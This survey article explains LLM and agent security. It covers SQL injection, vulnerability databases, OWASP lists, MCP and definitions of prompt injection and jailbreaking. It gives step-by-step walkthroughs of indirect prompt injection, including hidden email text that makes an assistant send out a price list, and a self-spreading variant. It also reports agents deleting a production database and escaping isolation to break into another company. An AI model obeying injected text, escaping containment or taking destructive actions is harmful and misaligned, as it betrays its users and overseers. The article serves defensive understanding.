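# LLM security and agent security: scope, threat taxonomies and differences from classic application security

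## How classic application security works, and how LLM applications and agents are built

LLM security is the study of how attackers can abuse applications that send text to a large language model (LLM) and use its output, and how developers can prevent this. Agent security covers the same questions for systems in which the model also chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending an email. Both fields took much of their vocabulary from classic application security, the practice of finding, classifying and fixing flaws in conventional software such as web applications. Classic application security has working definitions of a flaw, a public numbering system for known flaws, and dependable fixes for some types of flaw.

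### Vulnerabilities, exploits and trust boundaries

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use to make a system break its owner's rules. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions. One of the narrowest covers only a software mistake that causes unintended behaviour, while wider ones include weaknesses in design, internal controls and the procedures people follow. The choice of definition matters for LLMs because a model can act on a stranger's instruction even when the code around it contains no programming mistake.

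An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. According to the engineering society IEEE, a vulnerability causes harm only if an attacker can reach it and is able to exploit it. Defenders therefore write a threat model, a description of who they expect to attack, what that attacker can already do, and what needs protecting. For an online shop, they might assume that the attacker can fill in any form and change anything in their own browser, but doesn't have an administrator's password. The attack surface is every place where this attacker can enter data or send requests, including the search box and the login page.

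A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The shop's main trust boundary is between the customer's browser and the shop's server. Programmers often misplace it. *CWE-89*, an entry in the catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the US non-profit MITRE, includes a program that copies a value from a browser cookie straight into a database query. Attackers can easily change a cookie because it is on their side of the boundary, but the programmer may have assumed they could not.

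### A SQL injection, step by step

SQL is the language in which applications query databases, and SQL injection is the standard example of a flaw at a trust boundary. MITRE's entry works through a page on which a user, after logging in, searches for items by name. The page should show only items which that user owns. The application makes its query by joining fixed text to two values, the user's name and whatever the user typed:

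```
"SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + userName +
"' AND itemname = '" + typedText + "'"
```

If a user called wiley types "lamp", the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'lamp'
```

The single quotation marks show the database where each value begins and ends. But wiley can type a quotation mark too. Suppose he types a word, then a quotation mark, then OR and a comparison that is always true. His quotation mark closes the value early, and the database parses everything after it as part of the query. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition now has this logical form:

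```
(owner is wiley AND itemname is that word) OR true
```

Every row in the table satisfies the condition, so wiley gets everybody's items even though the ownership rule is still in the query. MITRE adds that a similar input can append a second command that deletes the whole table if the database server accepts several statements at once.

An obvious remedy is to filter the input, and it works badly. A filter that rejects quotation marks also rejects a customer called O'Reilly, and one that strips them records his name wrongly. Lists of forbidden patterns have so many loopholes that MITRE calls them ineffective here. The better remedy is a parameterised query, in which the application sends the database a template with gaps and supplies the values separately:

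```
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?
```

The template alone determines which parts are commands and which are values. The database puts wiley's text into the second gap as a value and never parses it as code. If he repeats his attack, the database looks for an item whose name is the entire string, including the quotation mark, and presumably finds none. Names that contain an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, also work. MITRE warns that developers can still lose this protection by assembling query strings by hand inside the procedure that was meant to be safe. It also recommends least privilege as a second layer of defense, which means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. For example, a database account that can only read one table limits the damage if an injection succeeds.

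The repair spread slowly. SQL injection is nearly 30 years old, David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He says the attacks peaked around 2010 and that better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins and data leaks. He now considers the flaw rare in websites.

### How the field names, counts and ranks flaws

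CWE-89 is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of weakness in software and hardware. Some entries are more general than others. CWE-89 falls under a broad class that covers all injection, and it has a narrower variant for Hibernate, a database library. An entry describes the weakness, its usual consequences and ways to prevent it, and gives code examples.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual flaws in specific products. In September 2026, GCVE's *CWE-89* page, from a public vulnerability database, showed 28,436 records for SQL injection, though its sources may overlap. This count is in some tension with David C's claim that the flaw has become rare, but the two aren't directly comparable. The records have accumulated over years and cover products of every size, whereas David C is describing websites today.

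According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the CVE list dates from 1999. Whoever finds a flaw reports it to MITRE or another organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers. According to the CVE Program, there are more than 400 such organisations. Each record must name the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code base. A vendor that rejects the finding can have the record marked as disputed. The process is based on the assumption that a flaw is in an identifiable piece of code that someone can patch.

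NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to these records, including the CWE type, a severity score and the affected versions. NIST used to attempt this for every record. Under rules from 2026, it gives priority to flaws on a federal list of those known to be under attack, flaws in software that the US government uses, and flaws in certain critical software. It changed the rules because of the volume of new records. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new records for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI tools. VulnCheck's figures show that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed about level.

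The severity score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Current versions rate a flaw as high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS does not measure risk. The NVD scores only a flaw's innate characteristics and leaves each organisation to adjust for its own circumstances. When a vendor announces a flaw without any details, the NVD assumes the worst and assigns 10.0, so a top score does not always mean that a flaw is known to be severe. Because there are so many records, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) advises security teams to also consider whether attackers are using a flaw, whether the affected system is exposed, and how much a break-in would harm the business.

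The best-known ranking of web flaws is the Top 10 from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) puts broken access control first, meaning failures to keep users from data or functions they have no right to. Injection is fifth. The ten categories are broad and cover 248 CWE types. OWASP used test results from more than 2.8 million applications, but it reserves two of the ten places for risks chosen through a survey of practitioners, because years can pass between the discovery of a weakness and the day when testers can check for it at scale. Flaws specific to LLMs are likely to appear in such data with the same delay. OWASP keeps separate lists for LLM applications and agents.

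### What an LLM application sends to its model

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It repeats this to produce a reply. All the text the model receives at one step is its context window, and the application around the model must reassemble that text for each step.

A typical application begins the model's input with the developer's instructions, which set out the model's job and its limits. It then adds the user's request and, in a chat, the earlier messages. Many applications also retrieve documents, using a search component that finds passages relevant to the request in a store of files and copies them into the input. David C gives the example of a tool for recruiters. The developer's instructions tell the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the application then appends each candidate's CV,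 so part of the model's input is written by someone with no access to the system.

This joins strings, much as the vulnerable query did. Developers can put markers around the CV to label it as data, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that trusted and untrusted text enters the model as a single stream, with no separation by source. The model has no equivalent of the question marks in a parameterised query. This makes it vulnerable to prompt injection, which is the use of text to make a model depart from what its developer or user intended.

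### How an agent adds tools, memory and a loop

An application that only displays the model's reply can do limited damage. In an agent, the model carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and parameters in the context window. To call a tool, the model outputs a short structured text that names the tool and fills in the parameters. Ordinary code outside the model parses this text, runs the function and appends the result to the context window. The model then produces its next step, and the cycle continues until it gives a final answer.

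The model only outputs text. The code that receives the text determines whether it leads to any action, and a developer can put checks there. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this place the action boundary, which covers file access, commands, network traffic and changes to stored state. The researchers want a reference monitor at that boundary, a trusted component that checks every security-relevant request against a policy before it takes effect. They treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system treats the programs it runs.

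Many agents also have memory. The application saves notes or past conversations and copies some of them into the context window in later sessions, so text from one session can influence a task a month later.

Developers once had to write a separate connection for every outside service. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to give AI applications a common way to connect to external systems. When the MCP project announced its July 2026 version, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

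The Model Context Protocol (MCP) divides work among hosts, clients and servers, as its *Architecture* (2026) page describes. The host is the application the user runs, and it manages the model and the permissions. Servers offer tools and data, such as a file store or a company database. The host creates one client for each server, and that client talks only to that server. By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

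That isolation covers only the connections. The host gathers what the servers return and places it in the context window, where a passage from a public website can end up next to a confidential record. MCP does not dictate what an application then does with the material, according to the Model Context Protocol overview. The specification also leaves some protection to the host's discretion. The Model Context Protocol project's draft page on tools recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the user see a call's inputs before it is sent. A March post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers says that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard such confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which confines the agent to a restricted environment.

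### An email assistant and its trust boundaries

For example, a company might give its employees an assistant with three tools, which read the user's inbox, search company files and send email. An employee asks it to answer a supplier's question about a late order.

1. The host program gives the model the developer's instructions, the three tool descriptions and the employee's request.
2. The model outputs a call to the inbox tool. The program runs it with the employee's login and appends the supplier's message to the context window.
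3. The model outputs a file search for the order number, and the program appends the passages it finds.
4. The model outputs a call to the mail tool with a recipient, a subject and a text. The program sends the message from the employee's address.

By the fourth step, the context window holds text written by the developer, the employee, the supplier and whoever wrote the company files. The call to the mail tool consists of a recipient and a message, and does not record whose text led the model to choose them.

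| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Who could have shaped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee to assistant | The request | The employee who logged in |
| Inbox to context window | Sender's name, subject, body, attachments | Anyone who can send mail to the address |
| Company files to context window | Passages from the search | Colleagues, and outsiders whose documents someone saved |
| Model output to tools | Tool calls with their parameters | Anyone with text in the context window |
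| Mail tool to the outside world | Messages, with any company data in them | Anyone with text in the context window |

The second row is the clearest case of untrusted content, since a stranger needs only an email address to put text there. The file store is harder to classify because most of its text comes from colleagues but some comes from outsiders, such as a supplier's PDF that somebody filed last year. The fourth row is the action boundary, and requests that cross it carry the employee's authority regardless of where they came from.

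The MCP maintainers judge such a combination using a rule of thumb from the software developer Simon Willison. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls the three together the lethal trifecta, and the email assistant has all of them. The maintainers say the risk of a tool that searches email depends on what else the agent can do in the same session. If the assistant could only save a plain-text draft for the employee to check and send, it would still process strangers' mail, but an attacker would have much less to gain by writing to it.

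## What counts as LLM security and as agent security

If the company removed the email assistant's tools and only pasted messages into the model for a summary, it would have an LLM application. A malicious message could still make the summary misleading, and preventing that is part of LLM security. With the tools restored, the same message might lead the assistant to send company files to a stranger, which agent security aims to prevent.

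The two areas overlap because an agent of this kind contains a language model. When the cyber agencies of the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on agents in spring 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) noted that agents inherit the risks of LLMs, according to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026). It is less clear whether damage that an agent does by mistake, with no attacker involved, is a security problem.

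### From adversarial machine learning to two OWASP lists

The oldest part of the field is adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can fool or corrupt models that learn from data. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the early 2010s. Researchers first studied poisoning, where an attacker plants altered examples in the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Later they studied membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, and backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger. Much of this work concerned image classifiers, whose only output was a label.

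Xu and colleagues report that, from 2020 onward, developers gave language models retrieved documents and then tools. This gave attackers more places to insert text and more ways to get data out, and a small manipulation could affect every later step of a task. Defences built on the older assumptions can fail here.

OWASP released its first Top 10 for LLM applications in 2023, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) still defines the list's subject as applications powered by large language models. This focus suits most of the companies that need the list. A bank that rents access to a model, for example, can't retrain it but can control what goes into the prompt and what the bank's software does with the reply.

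Agents were at first one topic within that list. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) summarises the 2025 edition's entry on excessive agency, or more functions, permissions or autonomy than a task requires. The entry already described agents that call a model repeatedly and use its earlier outputs to choose the next action.

OWASP also set up an Agentic Security Initiative, which Sotiropoulos co-leads. The initiative and its parent project published a catalogue of agent threats, a guide for developers and a report on governance. On 10 December 2025 they released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) says took more than 100 contributors and over a year of work. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments that year and had brought a different class of threats. Rock Lambros, a member of the initiative's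 core team, said that LLM security had focused on single interactions with a model, while agentic security deals with what happens once models can plan, persist and delegate work.

Real Python goes further and claims that risks such as goal hijacking and rogue agents have no equivalent in a single exchange with a model. This seems right for rogue agents, which depart from their purpose while carrying out actions, but it is less convincing for goal hijacking. Sotiropoulos describes goal hijacking as an attack through instructions hidden in emails, PDFs or retrieved text, and the same instructions can mislead a model that only writes summaries. The attack does more harm when the target is an agent, because an agent has tools.

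### The model as a component and the model as an actor

In its August 2026 LLM list, OWASP explicitly distinguished an LLM as a component from an LLM as an actor. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security software vendor Mend.io, explains that the LLM list covers a model that serves as one component of an application. Once the model has tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions, and downstream consequences, it becomes an actor and the agent list applies.

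Accounts of the rule differ on whether the LLM list still applies then. Mend.io tells readers to move to the agent list, whereas Cyber Security News reports that OWASP wants teams to use both lists together. Using both makes more sense, because a model that gains tools keeps every weakness it had without them. OWASP (2026) announced in September that the new LLM edition includes a mapping to the agent list, which would be little use to a team that had to choose one list.

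Mend.io turns the rule into questions that a company can ask about each AI component it finds:

- Can it call tools or other systems?
- Does it keep state between sessions?
- What can it write to, and what depends on that?

The email assistant calls tools and writes to the outside world, so it is an actor even if it keeps no memory from one day to the next. David C's recruiting tool is harder to classify, because whether a model is an actor depends partly on what the surrounding software does with its output. The tool's model only scores CVs and has no tools or memory, so on its own it looks like a component. But if the company's software automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, an applicant who manipulates the model changes who gets an interview.

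*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing more narrowly, by its loop of repeated tool calls. The recruiting tool is not an agent by this definition, no matter how much depends on its score.

### What NIST counts as an agent system

On 8 January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US agency NIST published *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. It defines an AI agent system as having at least one generative AI model and scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. NIST limited its questions to systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. It generally left out chatbots and systems that retrieve documents but do not act autonomously.

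NIST's scope is narrower than the tool-loop definition. If the email assistant could only read messages and search files, it would still call tools in a loop, but it would change nothing outside itself. It could still be dangerous, however. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes an attack in which an app leaked a user's conversations by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. A company that followed NIST's scope too literally might overlook such an agent because it cannot edit or delete anything.

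NIST asked about risks that come from the model and set aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as errors in login checks. Some of these risks involve an attacker, who might use indirect prompt injection (instructions hidden in content the model reads), poison the training data or plant a backdoor. NIST also included risks that uncompromised models pose to the traditional goals of computer security: confidentiality (keeping data from people with no right to it), integrity (protecting data from improper changes) and availability (keeping systems working).

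One of NIST's examples is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a goal in a way its designers did not want. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* states that such models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". A request for comments is nonbinding and carries less weight than a standard, but it shows that a standards agency was willing to classify harm without an attacker as a security problem.

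### Three activities that share the name "AI security"

People also use "AI security" for work that has little to do with protecting a model. In its draft cybersecurity profile for AI, which was open for comment until 30 January 2026, NIST separates three activities:

| Activity | Example with the company's email |
| --- | --- |
| Securing AI systems | Stopping a malicious message from taking control of the email assistant |
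| Using AI for defence | Running a model that spots malicious messages before they reach the inbox |
| Thwarting attackers who use AI | Preparing staff for fraudulent messages that criminals wrote with a model |

LLM security and agent security belong in the first row, but the rows can affect each other, and NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles. For example, a model that scans incoming mail reads text from strangers, so the company also has to protect it from prompt injection. Xu and colleagues distinguish the "self-security" of agents from the use of agents in cyber offence and defence, and argue that progress in each drives progress in the other.

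The distinction matters when responding to an incident. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes several roles that AI can play in an incident. An AI system can be the victim, an attacker can use one to write better phishing emails, or a defender can use one in a honeypot, a decoy system that deceives attackers. Responders would have to examine the AI system itself in the first case, but perhaps not in the others.

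Some recent US government documents call AI "super intelligence", or SI, without implying a system more capable than people. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. NIST has accordingly renamed its draft the *Cyber SI Profile*, and the page about it calls ordinary text and image generators "Generative SI".

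### Security and safety

AI safety covers harm from any cause, including accidents. Security is narrower and usually involves someone trying to make a system break its owner's rules. If the email assistant confuses two suppliers with similar names and sends one of them the other's prices, the company has lost confidential data even though nobody attacked it. Most people would call this a safety or reliability failure. If a supplier had written a message designed to cause the same mistake, it would be a security failure, though the damage would be the same.

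NIST is considering a similar division for its incident-response guidance. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

Published threat lists mix attacks with failures that need no attacker. OWASP's LLM list includes misinformation, meaning false output that people or programs believe. Xu and colleagues count poor reasoning and poor decisions among the threats to agents, alongside jailbreaks and backdoors. Grouping attacks and failures together is practical because the same permission check may limit the damage from both, but "security threat" then covers almost anything an agent can do wrong.

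In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA tried to define the boundary more precisely in voluntary guidance aimed mainly at organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of the problem in such an incident, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. Both terms apply if a rogue agent compromises somebody else's system.

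"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The agencies therefore exclude from the definition any action an agent takes in obeying an injected prompt. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga says he considers this exclusion one of several blind spots that leave the outside victims of agents without guidance.

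The exclusion is a defensible way to sort incidents by cause, because an agent under prompt injection is already the target of an attack and the ordinary rules for cybersecurity incidents can apply. But responders may not know for days whose text led to a tool call, so they may have to contain the agent before they know which guidance to follow.

### Defining a failure by the attacker or by the broken rule

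Classic application security normally assumes an attacker, both when it defines a vulnerability and when it models threats. Applying the same assumption to agents gives an adversary-based definition, in which a security failure occurs when someone causes an agent to act against the interests of its owner or user.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead defines agent security in terms of a security policy, a set of constraints on what the agent may do and where information may flow. An authorised user, an administrator or the developer sets the policy, and text from outside cannot extend the agent's permissions. The aim is to prevent prohibited actions and information flows "regardless of their cause", whether an attacker manipulated the model, the model made an error, or it pursued a goal that its developers did not intend.

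The two definitions also differ on failed attempts. If a malicious email causes the assistant to request a forbidden transfer and the software blocks it, an attack has still taken place under the adversary-based definition. Under the other definition, a blocked action is not a security violation.

The main argument for their approach is that code can check a tool call without determining why the model made it. A rule that the assistant may send mail only to existing suppliers works equally well against a criminal's hidden instruction and the model's own mistake, and it still applies if the company replaces the model. An adversary-based definition may require an investigation before anyone can say whether a failure was a security failure.

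The researchers cover only what crosses the agent's action boundary. They leave aside other parts of AI safety, such as how to stop models from hallucinating or deceiving people. If the assistant gives an employee a false summary of a contract, it has broken no rule about actions, even if the employee then makes an expensive mistake.

The weakness of the policy-based definition is that somebody has to write the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and denies it everything else in the user's session. Nobody could have written this policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions should change again, but by then the agent's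 context window may already contain a stranger's text.

A system can also enforce a bad policy perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not show that it captures what the user wanted, and treats this as an open research problem. Suppose the email assistant has permission to write to any address and sends the price list to the wrong supplier. It has broken no written rule, so on a strict reading there was no security failure. Under an adversary-based definition, there was also no security failure if the assistant made the mistake on its own, but there was one if an outsider deliberately caused it.

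### Five cases

The definitions agree on the case where an outsider uses a hidden instruction to make an agent steal files that its policy protects. They differ on the cases below. The last column refers to the scope of NIST's January request.

| Case | Did someone attack the AI system? | Did an agent take a prohibited action? | Does it fall within NIST's scope? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Path traversal in a chat interface | Yes, through ordinary code | No | No, other software has the same flaw |
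| Jailbreak that yields forbidden text | Yes | Usually not | Not for a chatbot |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | No | Only if a policy prohibited it | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No outsider did | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals write malware with a model | Not necessarily | No | No |

In a path traversal attack, someone requests a file using a path that leads out of the folder they are allowed to see. If a chat page lets users download their old uploads and the server fails to check the path, an attacker could read other people's files without sending the model anything. It makes little sense to call this an LLM flaw, because removing the model would leave it unchanged. A literal reading of OWASP's scope would still include it, because the application uses an LLM. A stricter criterion would exclude it by counting only LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities, whose exploitation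 requires an action or output of the model.

The answer changes if the same bug is in an agent's file-reading tool and an attacker's text leads the model to supply the path. The request then crosses the agent's action boundary. Under the policy-based definition, the result is a security failure if the policy confines the agent to one folder.

In a **jailbreak**, a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions that its developer's policy forbids. The adversary-based definition counts this as LLM security because the user is an attacker deliberately defeating the developer's rules. Xu and colleagues agree, listing jailbreaking among the threats from outside adversaries. The policy in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead covers actions and information flows. Showing text to the person who asked for it normally doesn't violate that policy, unless the text contains data that person has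 no right to see. Safety researchers can also claim jailbreaks as their subject, since the harm depends on what the user does with the text.

In 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database. No attacker was involved, so the incident was an accident under the adversary-based definition. But Sotiropoulos uses it as his example of a rogue agent, one of the ten risks on OWASP's agent list. It would also fall within the scope of NIST's request, because an uncompromised model damaged the integrity and availability of data.

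The policy-based answer depends on whether a policy prohibited the agent from deleting production data. If one did, the deletion was a security failure. If the agent had permission to delete the data, the fault was in the policy. The October guidance avoids part of this difficulty by including implicit policies, since hardly any operator wants an agent to erase a live database. However, that guidance is mainly for training and evaluation, and software that has to decide whether to block a command can't use an implicit policy.

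In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped the isolation meant to contain them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had directed them, so the adversary-based definition covers OpenAI's side of the event only if the agents count as the adversary. The policy-based definition covers it either way. For Hugging Face, the event was an intrusion under both definitions.

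**Malware.** When criminals use a model to write malware, the model is their tool and the targets are other people's computers. An attack falls under LLM or agent security only if it is directed against the AI system or the people it works for. NIST's request excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, and its draft profile places such misuse under thwarting AI-enabled attacks. If the criminals had to jailbreak the model before it would write the malware, the jailbreak was an attack on the model and belongs to LLM security. The model's developer would need to investigate it, but the victims' infections would still be ordinary malware incidents.

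## Prompt injection, and how it differs from jailbreaking and SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" deliberately refers to SQL injection. The comparison explains the cause of prompt injection fairly well but is a poor guide to fixing it, and there is some reason to doubt that language models will ever have an equivalent of the parameterised query.

### Discovery and naming

The AI security company Preamble found the flaw while giving classification tasks to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It reported the problem to OpenAI privately on 3 May 2022 and published its account on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The company first called the attack "command injection", according to its *5 Years of Defending AI*, and kept the method secret because it was so simple and effective.

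Before Preamble published, Riley Goodside had posted examples of the attack on Twitter on 11 September. He told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore his and output a joke instead. GPT-3 output the joke, even when he warned it that the text might contain tricks. Simon Willison named the attack on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). In December, Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022) credited Jon Cefalu with the private report in May and Goodside with the public discovery.

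Willison hoped for a fix like SQL's parameterised queries, with instructions sent to GPT-3 in one parameter and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for instructions and input, and that the model still followed commands placed in the input field. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had no reliable answer to this one. In April 2023 he added a note to his original post saying that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

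Early attackers typed their text straight into the model or posted it to a bot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could also plant text where someone else's model would later retrieve it, which they called indirect prompt injection. In one test, they put invisible text on a web page and opened the page in Microsoft's browser, where the Bing chatbot in the sidebar could read it. The hidden text affected the chatbot's behaviour, although the user had typed nothing malicious.

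### What counts as prompt injection

Willison's definition is narrower than the usual one, which covers any text that makes a model depart from what its developer or user intended. In a passage quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, he limits the term to attacks on applications that join untrusted input to a trusted prompt. If nothing is joined, he does not call it prompt injection. Putting the two definitions together gives three conditions:

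1. An application places trusted instructions and text that an attacker can influence in the same context window.
2. The attacker's text changes what the model outputs.
3. The new output departs from what the developer or the user intended.

The third condition excludes ordinary lies. If a supplier gives a false delivery date and the assistant repeats it in a summary, the assistant has still done what the employee asked, but with bad information. The supplier's message would be prompt injection if it made the assistant leave a rival's complaint out of the summary, because that would interfere with the task.

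In **direct** prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose the company's instructions tell the email assistant to write only to existing suppliers. An employee who wants to send a document elsewhere might type a fake developer update that cancels the rule. If the model accepts it, the employee has bypassed the company's limit. The gain may be small, because the assistant's tools run with the employee's own login, and someone who can already open a file and send email doesn't need an assistant to leak it. The danger is greater if the developer has given the tools wider access than the employee has.

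In **indirect** prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in content that the model reads for someone else:

1. A stranger sends the employee a message with a plausible question about a late order. It also contains text, invisible on the screen, which presents the company's price list as something the assistant must send to a second address before it can answer.
2. The employee asks the assistant to reply. The inbox tool returns the whole message, including the invisible part, and the program adds it to the context window.
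3. The model outputs a search for the price list, and the program adds the result.
4. The model outputs two calls to the mail tool. One sends the answer, and the other sends the price list to the stranger.

The attacker needed no password and had no direct contact with the assistant. Greshake and colleagues also described a version of the attack that spreads, in which the planted text makes an email assistant copy it into outgoing messages that other assistants may read.

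Some cases don't fit this division neatly. An attacker can put extra text on a web page so that anyone who copies a passage copies the attacker's words too. If an employee pastes that passage into an assistant, the malicious text arrives as user input, even though the employee is the victim. "Direct" and "indirect" usually describe the route of the text, so an investigator still has to find out who wrote it.

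### Whose rules a jailbreak breaks

A jailbreak defeats the safety training or policy that the model's developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, applies in every product that uses the model. Prompt injection violates the rules of one application or the wishes of the person using it.

The victims usually differ as well. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes jailbreaks as attempts by users to defeat the intent of the model's designer, typically to get content that could harm the public. It describes prompt injection as an outsider's attack on the user, which harms particular people by leaking their data or changing their files. This description fits indirect injection better than direct injection, where the user is the attacker, as in jailbreaking.

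| Attack on the email assistant | Who writes the text | Whose rules it breaks | Who is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting the model to write malware | Employee | The model's developer | People outside the company |
| Cancelling the limit on recipients | Employee | The company | The company |
| Having the price list sent out | Stranger | The company and the employee | The company and the employee |
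| Overcoming the model's trained refusal to send out passwords | Stranger | All three | The company and the employee |

The last row combines prompt injection and jailbreaking. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them distinct techniques but notes that an injection can deliver a jailbreak, and that a jailbreak can help an injection succeed.

Not everyone separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. According to the security vendor Pillar Security, however, both OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. This grouping has some logic, since both attacks manipulate a model through crafted input. Pillar Security objects that vendors advertise "prompt injection protection" without specifying which attacks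 they mean, so a buyer may get a product that addresses only jailbreaks.

The narrower usage seems better for choosing defences. A jailbreak filter can look for requests about weapons or malware, but an injected request to forward a price list contains nothing forbidden and is harmful only because of who wrote it and where the file would go.

### The argument that prompt injection may never be fixed

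The most careful comparison with SQL injection comes from David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). David C considers the comparison dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a similar fix. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Parameterised queries closed SQL injection because they guarantee that the database never runs a supplied value as an instruction.
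2. A language model processes instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, and nothing enforces a separation between them.
3. Training a model, marking the data and filtering the input can make an attack less likely to succeed, but they guarantee nothing.
4. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has.

### Premise 1: the guarantee in SQL

The premise is correct for the values in a parameterised query, and the guarantee holds even against attacks nobody has thought of yet. However, the guarantee covers only the separation of code from values, so it doesn't prevent a false address from being stored in the database.

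David C also mentions cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as code in another person's browser, and buffer overflows, where input overwrites part of a program's memory. He writes that the fixes for all of these flaws enforce a separation between data and instructions. This is less clear for buffer overflows. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that a program's input can't run as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that this does not stop every attack, because an attacker can sometimes chain together pieces of code already in the program. SQL injection is therefore an unusually favourable comparison, since classic security also contains flaws that engineers have made much harder to exploit but have not eliminated.

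### Premise 2: one sequence of tokens

Nothing enforces a distinction between data and instructions in a model, but models do appear to learn one, and attackers can exploit how they learn it. David C's claim that a model makes no such distinction, and that there is "only ever 'next token'", therefore seems too strong.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models internally identify whose text they are processing. Chat applications wrap each part of the input in a role tag that labels it as, for example, the user's text or the model's own reasoning. In normal conversations, the tags and the writing style always match, so a researcher can't tell which the model relies on. Ye and colleagues therefore wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and used them to build probes, which detect a role from the model's internal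 state. Because only the tags differed, the probes could not learn to identify roles by style.

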